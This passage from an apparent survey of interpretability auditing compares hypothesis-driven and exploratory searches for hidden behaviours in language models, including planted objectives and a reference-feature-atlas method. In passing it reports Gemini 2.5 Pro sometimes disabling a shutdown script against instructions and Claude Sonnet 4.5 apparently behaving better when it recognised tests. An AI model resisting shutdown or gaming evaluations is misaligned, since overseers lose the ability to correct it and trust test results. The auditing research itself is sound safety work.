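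The researchers think planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training leaves concepts active where nothing in the prompt explains them. For instance, an auditor looking for a secret word can list the concepts active just before the model replies and pick out one that has not come up in the conversation. They report that similar strategies work on the models from the blind auditing game. In the randomNum case, by contrast, everything relevant was already in the prompt, so finding "max" and "min" in the activations would not show that those names caused the mistake. The descriptions from natural-language autoencoders usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

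This was a test of choosing between hypotheses, but some researchers think the tools are more useful for suggesting them. Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical. They looked at four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and judged that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts with untranslated answers. But such causes are easier to guess once someone has found them, and four cases are a small sample.

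The test also excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. That makes sense for a prediction test, but an auditor with access to the model could intervene. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the link between a cause and a behaviour may require access to the weights or circuits, although better tools for reading activations might also find it.

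## Which search to begin with in an unfamiliar model

An auditor who receives a new model with no known fault can begin by testing for particular concerns, or by scanning the model's features and forming hypotheses from what turns up. The auditor can also alternate between the two, using some of the evidence to propose explanations and the rest to check them. All three approaches have published advocates. AuditBench and Pando compared tools rather than starting points, so the arguments rest mostly on single cases, the history of other sciences and some arithmetic.

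### Starting from named concerns

An auditor who starts from specific concerns lists ways the model might be unsafe, such as lying to users or behaving better when it recognises a test, and looks for each one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this as finding components for given roles. A common tool is a probe. Because the question is definite, the auditor can choose good training examples for the probe and decide beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis.

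Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to favour purpose-built tests after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly proved false. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) concludes that autoencoders are powerful for exploring without a specific target, but that researchers who know what they want to study do better by building a dataset for it.

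The team also recommends trying the easiest methods first, including those that don't involve the model's internals. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that requesting the next problem would get it shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they stopped there. They would have needed another method if the written reasoning had not revealed the conflict.

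An older argument for working from hypotheses comes from Platt (1964). In *Strong Inference*, he argued that some sciences advance faster because their researchers follow a strict routine. They devise several rival hypotheses, run an experiment that will exclude at least one, and repeat the process with refined versions of those that remain. Platt took the emphasis on rivals from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had warned that a scientist with a single hypothesis grows attached to it.

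*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case that fits this routine well, Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Either the model had become safer, or it behaved well because it recognised the tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations. If the model had simply become safer, the rate should have stayed near zero, but it rose to about 8%. The steering could also have raised the rate by damaging the model, and testing that requires a separate control, such as steering with an unrelated vector.

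Platt's routine can exclude only hypotheses that someone has thought of, and he leaves it to other writers to explain how to invent them. A later assessment, also called *Strong Inference*, reports that critics have accused him of idealising his favourite fields and getting their history wrong. Those criticisms weaken his explanation of molecular biology's rapid progress more than his advice to test rival hypotheses against one another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues followed similar advice when they built prompts on which three binding mechanisms would give different answers.

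### Scanning first

People who recommend scanning first doubt that an auditor can list the right concerns in advance. Sharkey and colleagues point out that neural networks often solve problems in ways that people would not. Researchers understood the clock method of modular addition only after a network had learned it. Some image classifiers have identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them, which a list of concerns about a fish classifier would probably not have mentioned. The alternative is to break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what they do, and test those hypotheses. Some researchers still hope to understand whole networks this way, partly because a model that conceals its aims may behave just like one that doesn't.

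The historian of science Steinle (1997) argues in *Entering New Fields* that scientists in other fields also typically run exploratory experiments when they have no theory, or even a set of concepts, to work from. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, list the guidelines he found, which include varying many conditions systematically and looking for stable rules and ways to represent them. Interpretability researchers are only partly in this position, because they have concepts such as the induction head but no theory that predicts which mechanisms a new model will contain.

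Exploration can also be more efficient. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, argues that biologists with "wide" instruments may stop testing one hypothesis at a time for this reason. A trained transcoder is wide in a similar sense, because a researcher can use it on many prompts without training anything new. DeepMind's team prefers simple methods but says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has transcoders and can easily make the graphs.

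The most direct evidence that a hypothesis can hinder discovery comes from a small experiment with students. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, invented a dataset of the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, for example that women who took more steps had a lower body mass index, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other group only to report what it concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla.

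Students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher call them almost five times more likely to find it, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 30% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 67% of the others did. The comparison involved only 33 students, and its P value of 0.034 is weak evidence that the difference wasn't due to chance.

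Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, replied that a gorilla is a poor stand-in for a scientific discovery, because everyone recognises a gorilla but a finding may be invisible to someone without the right theory. They also deny that exploration can be free of hypotheses, since choosing a tool, like choosing a fishing net, already involves a guess about what is worth catching. They cite a study in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They say the radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for something unusual. In a further reply, *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) conclude that the alternative to a blinding hypothesis is a better hypothesis.

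Yanai and Lercher (2021) object in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that this stretches the word "hypothesis" to cover every expectation a scientist might have. They use the word to mean an idea that someone sets out to test. On their account, the gorilla served only to show whether the students had plotted the data.

A feature scan can find only what the autoencoder's training and the sample of text allow. But an auditor who is busy testing whether a model flatters its users may overlook something that such a scan could reveal. The students missed the gorilla because they skipped a quick plot of their data, and an auditor could avoid a similar mistake by running a routine scan as well as any planned tests. The scan would be less revealing than the plot, though, because few findings in a model are as recognisable as a gorilla. In AuditBench, the auditing agent sometimes had useful evidence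 and still failed to form the right hypothesis.

### How much a positive result means

The same positive result can be strong evidence in one search and weak evidence in another. Suppose an auditor has a test that detects a mechanism 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. These figures are invented for illustration. If p is the probability of the mechanism before the test, the probability after a positive result is

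0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

Imagine running the test on 1,000 candidates, each a possible mechanism in some model.

| | Each has a 30% chance of being real | Each has a 1% chance of being real |
|---|---|---|
| Real mechanisms | 300 | 10 |
| Real mechanisms detected | 270 | 9 |
| False alarms | 35 | 49.5 |
| Share of positive results that are real | 89% | 15% |

The 30% column might describe an auditor who already has behavioural evidence for a concern. A wide scan is closer to the 1% column, because it tries many candidates that nobody had reason to suspect. Testing a list of far-fetched concerns also belongs in the 1% column, because naming a concern doesn't make it likely.

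An auditor can make a scan's positive results more reliable by requiring stronger evidence. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces false alarms to 0.1% but detects only 60% of the real mechanisms. At a prior probability of 1%, about 86% of the positive results are then real. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the original threshold and add a second test of the same quality. Two positive results raise the probability from 1% to about 77%, provided that the tests' errors are independent. If the same peculiarity of the autoencoder causes false positives in both tests, the second adds little or no evidence.

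A negative result is evidence against only the mechanism tested. If the auditor gave that mechanism a prior probability of 30%, the result lowers it to about 4%. If the auditor also thinks there is a 20% chance of some unrelated hidden behaviour that is not on the list, that chance stays at 20%.

In practice, auditors don't know the error rates that these calculations require. AuditBench allowed ten guesses per run, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often false alarms occur. A test for a known mechanism may also perform worse in a new model than in the one where researchers developed it. It can miss a mechanism that works through different heads, and it can give a false alarm if another algorithm fits the same evidence, as often happened in the small arithmetic networks.

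### Setting known features aside

One way to shorten a scan's list of candidates is to remove whatever other models also contain. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one set of features on several models at once and call it an atlas. Researchers interpret these features only once. To audit a new model, they run the reference models and the new one on the same text, then fit a linear map from the atlas features to the new model's activations:

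h(x) = D z(x) + r(x)

Here h(x) is the new model's activation on text x, z(x) lists the activations of the atlas features, D is the fitted map, and r(x) is the remainder. The researchers then train a second sparse autoencoder on r(x).

Wu and Che worked with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo). They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, so that each omitted model could serve as an unfamiliar one. They then gave each a hidden objective by adding a small trained adapter. The three objectives were promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

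In six runs, three for each model, the feature for the planted objective ranked first in the remainder. On Mistral, but not on Qwen, the researchers also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, whose best feature for the objective ranked 12th, and a dictionary shared by two models, whose best ranked 9th. When they suppressed the main features in the remainder as the model wrote, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of the test answers to none. It never appeared in the control answers. They warn that such interventions can make answers generic, so they treat this as a diagnosis and not a repair.

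The rankings are weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown behaviours. Wu and Che trained the second autoencoder on transcripts from the audit and ranked its features by how much more active they were when the objective appeared than in control transcripts. An auditor can make that comparison only after finding prompts that bring out the behaviour, so the test measured how well the method locates a behaviour that someone has already noticed.

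The researchers also examined an unaltered Qwen model. The atlas fitted Qwen much worse when the reference models didn't include it. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas reconstruction then changed its next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 1.25, compared with about 0.18 when Qwen was included. The autoencoder trained on Qwen's remainder had 6,723 features in use, compared with 2,939 for Mistral. The researchers chose among these features by comparing transcripts about politics with controls, so they had picked a topic before they began.

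The comparison identified a group of features related to emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights. Suppressing this group reduced the share of political test prompts that Qwen refused from 100% to 64%, and the share of its answers on social issues that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. Its answers on unrelated subjects, such as mathematics and recipes, were essentially unchanged. The features clearly affect Qwen's political and social responses, but nobody planted the behaviour, so the researchers have no known mechanism against which to check whether they found all of it.

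What counts as unusual depends on the reference models. Wu and Che note that the four used for Qwen were all Western-trained, and that adding one with a background closer to Qwen's might make the political features disappear from the remainder. A mechanism that all the reference models share will look normal, so if they have all learned to behave better under evaluation, an auditor who searches only the remainder will probably miss it.

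The remainder also contains more than what is distinctive about the new model. The atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's, but it also left 31–53% unexplained in the models used to build it. Qwen's figure was 53% when it was one of those models. Much of the remainder may therefore be ordinary computation that the atlas does not capture in any model.

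### Alternating between proposing and testing

By the end of the exchange over the gorilla experiment, both sides accepted that data and hypotheses influence each other. Yanai and Lercher describe a tumour project that began with the hypothesis that cancer cells pass through known states over time. The data gave little support for this but contained signs of an unusual, poorly characterised state. The researchers then generated new data to check whether the state was real before asking what it did.

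Felin and colleagues emphasise that a researcher needs expectations to notice anything unusual. Both groups discuss an electric current in the heart that its discoverers nicknamed "funny". Felin's co-author Denis Noble had worked on the current, and Felin's group says it was strange only relative to a 1975 model. Features from other models can give an auditor such expectations, as the atlas does, and so can an earlier version of the same model, if it is available.

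Auditors can use this alternation to guard against chance findings. Suppose an auditor compares all 6,723 features in Qwen's remainder on two kinds of transcript, and each feature has a 5% chance of appearing to matter when it does not. Even if none matters, about 336 will appear to. Retesting those 336 on the same transcripts would eliminate none of them, but only about 17 should pass a second test on transcripts set aside beforehand.

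New transcripts do not correct mistakes in the features themselves, because the same autoencoder could mislead the auditor both times. A different technique is a better check. Beauchemin and Staley report that the biologist Jean Brachet checked several techniques against one another when he explored where nucleic acids occur in cells. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can edit the prompt, change the activation, or build a new dataset for a probe. Mathwin's group similarly checked an ACDC graph with attention patterns and path patching.

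Exploring and testing can use the same methods. At the Large Hadron Collider, some searches look for particles that a particular theory predicts, and others look for unexpected signals of any kind. Beauchemin and Staley argue that these searches differ in what the physicists are trying to achieve and how they weigh the risk of error, and that neither kind has procedures of its own. An auditor might similarly accept many false alarms when listing suspicions but demand much stronger evidence before reporting that a model is deceptive.

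Google DeepMind's team recommends a time limit for exploration. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, stopping at least every few days to ask what they have found, and then try to show that their findings help with a measurable task. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working and advises against extending the limit more than once. In its summary of the post, the team still wants the first attempt at the task to use simple methods such as prompting and probing.

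One objection to the post is that major discoveries rarely come from people who plan around a measurable result. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict the effects of mechanics before he had invented it. The team concedes that basic science may produce the most important results and that strict time limits may prevent some of them. That loss matters less to an auditor with a release date, who needs a usable finding about one model and can't wait years for a breakthrough.

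### How Anthropic's team began

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes how Lindsey's team audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The team starts with an interesting question or behaviour, such as a model's awareness of being evaluated, then tries features, probes, steering and prefilled replies until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's team calls Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploration. It thinks the group has advantages that justify looser rules, but does not expect many other researchers to have those advantages.

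The Sonnet investigation began with a suspiciously good test result, which gave the researchers a specific concern to investigate. From there, sparse autoencoders, the more elaborate tool, did not beat ordinary steering at suppressing the model's awareness of evaluation. The example therefore supports open-ended exploration of a known anomaly more than it supports scanning a model's features without one.

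It is also unclear how far results from small or artificially altered models apply to an audit like this. DeepMind's team excludes GPT-2 Small and purpose-built model organisms from the settings it considers generally useful for exploration, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that do not carry over to frontier models. The team thinks projects on such models can still be valuable, but that they need a stronger argument for why their results should matter elsewhere.
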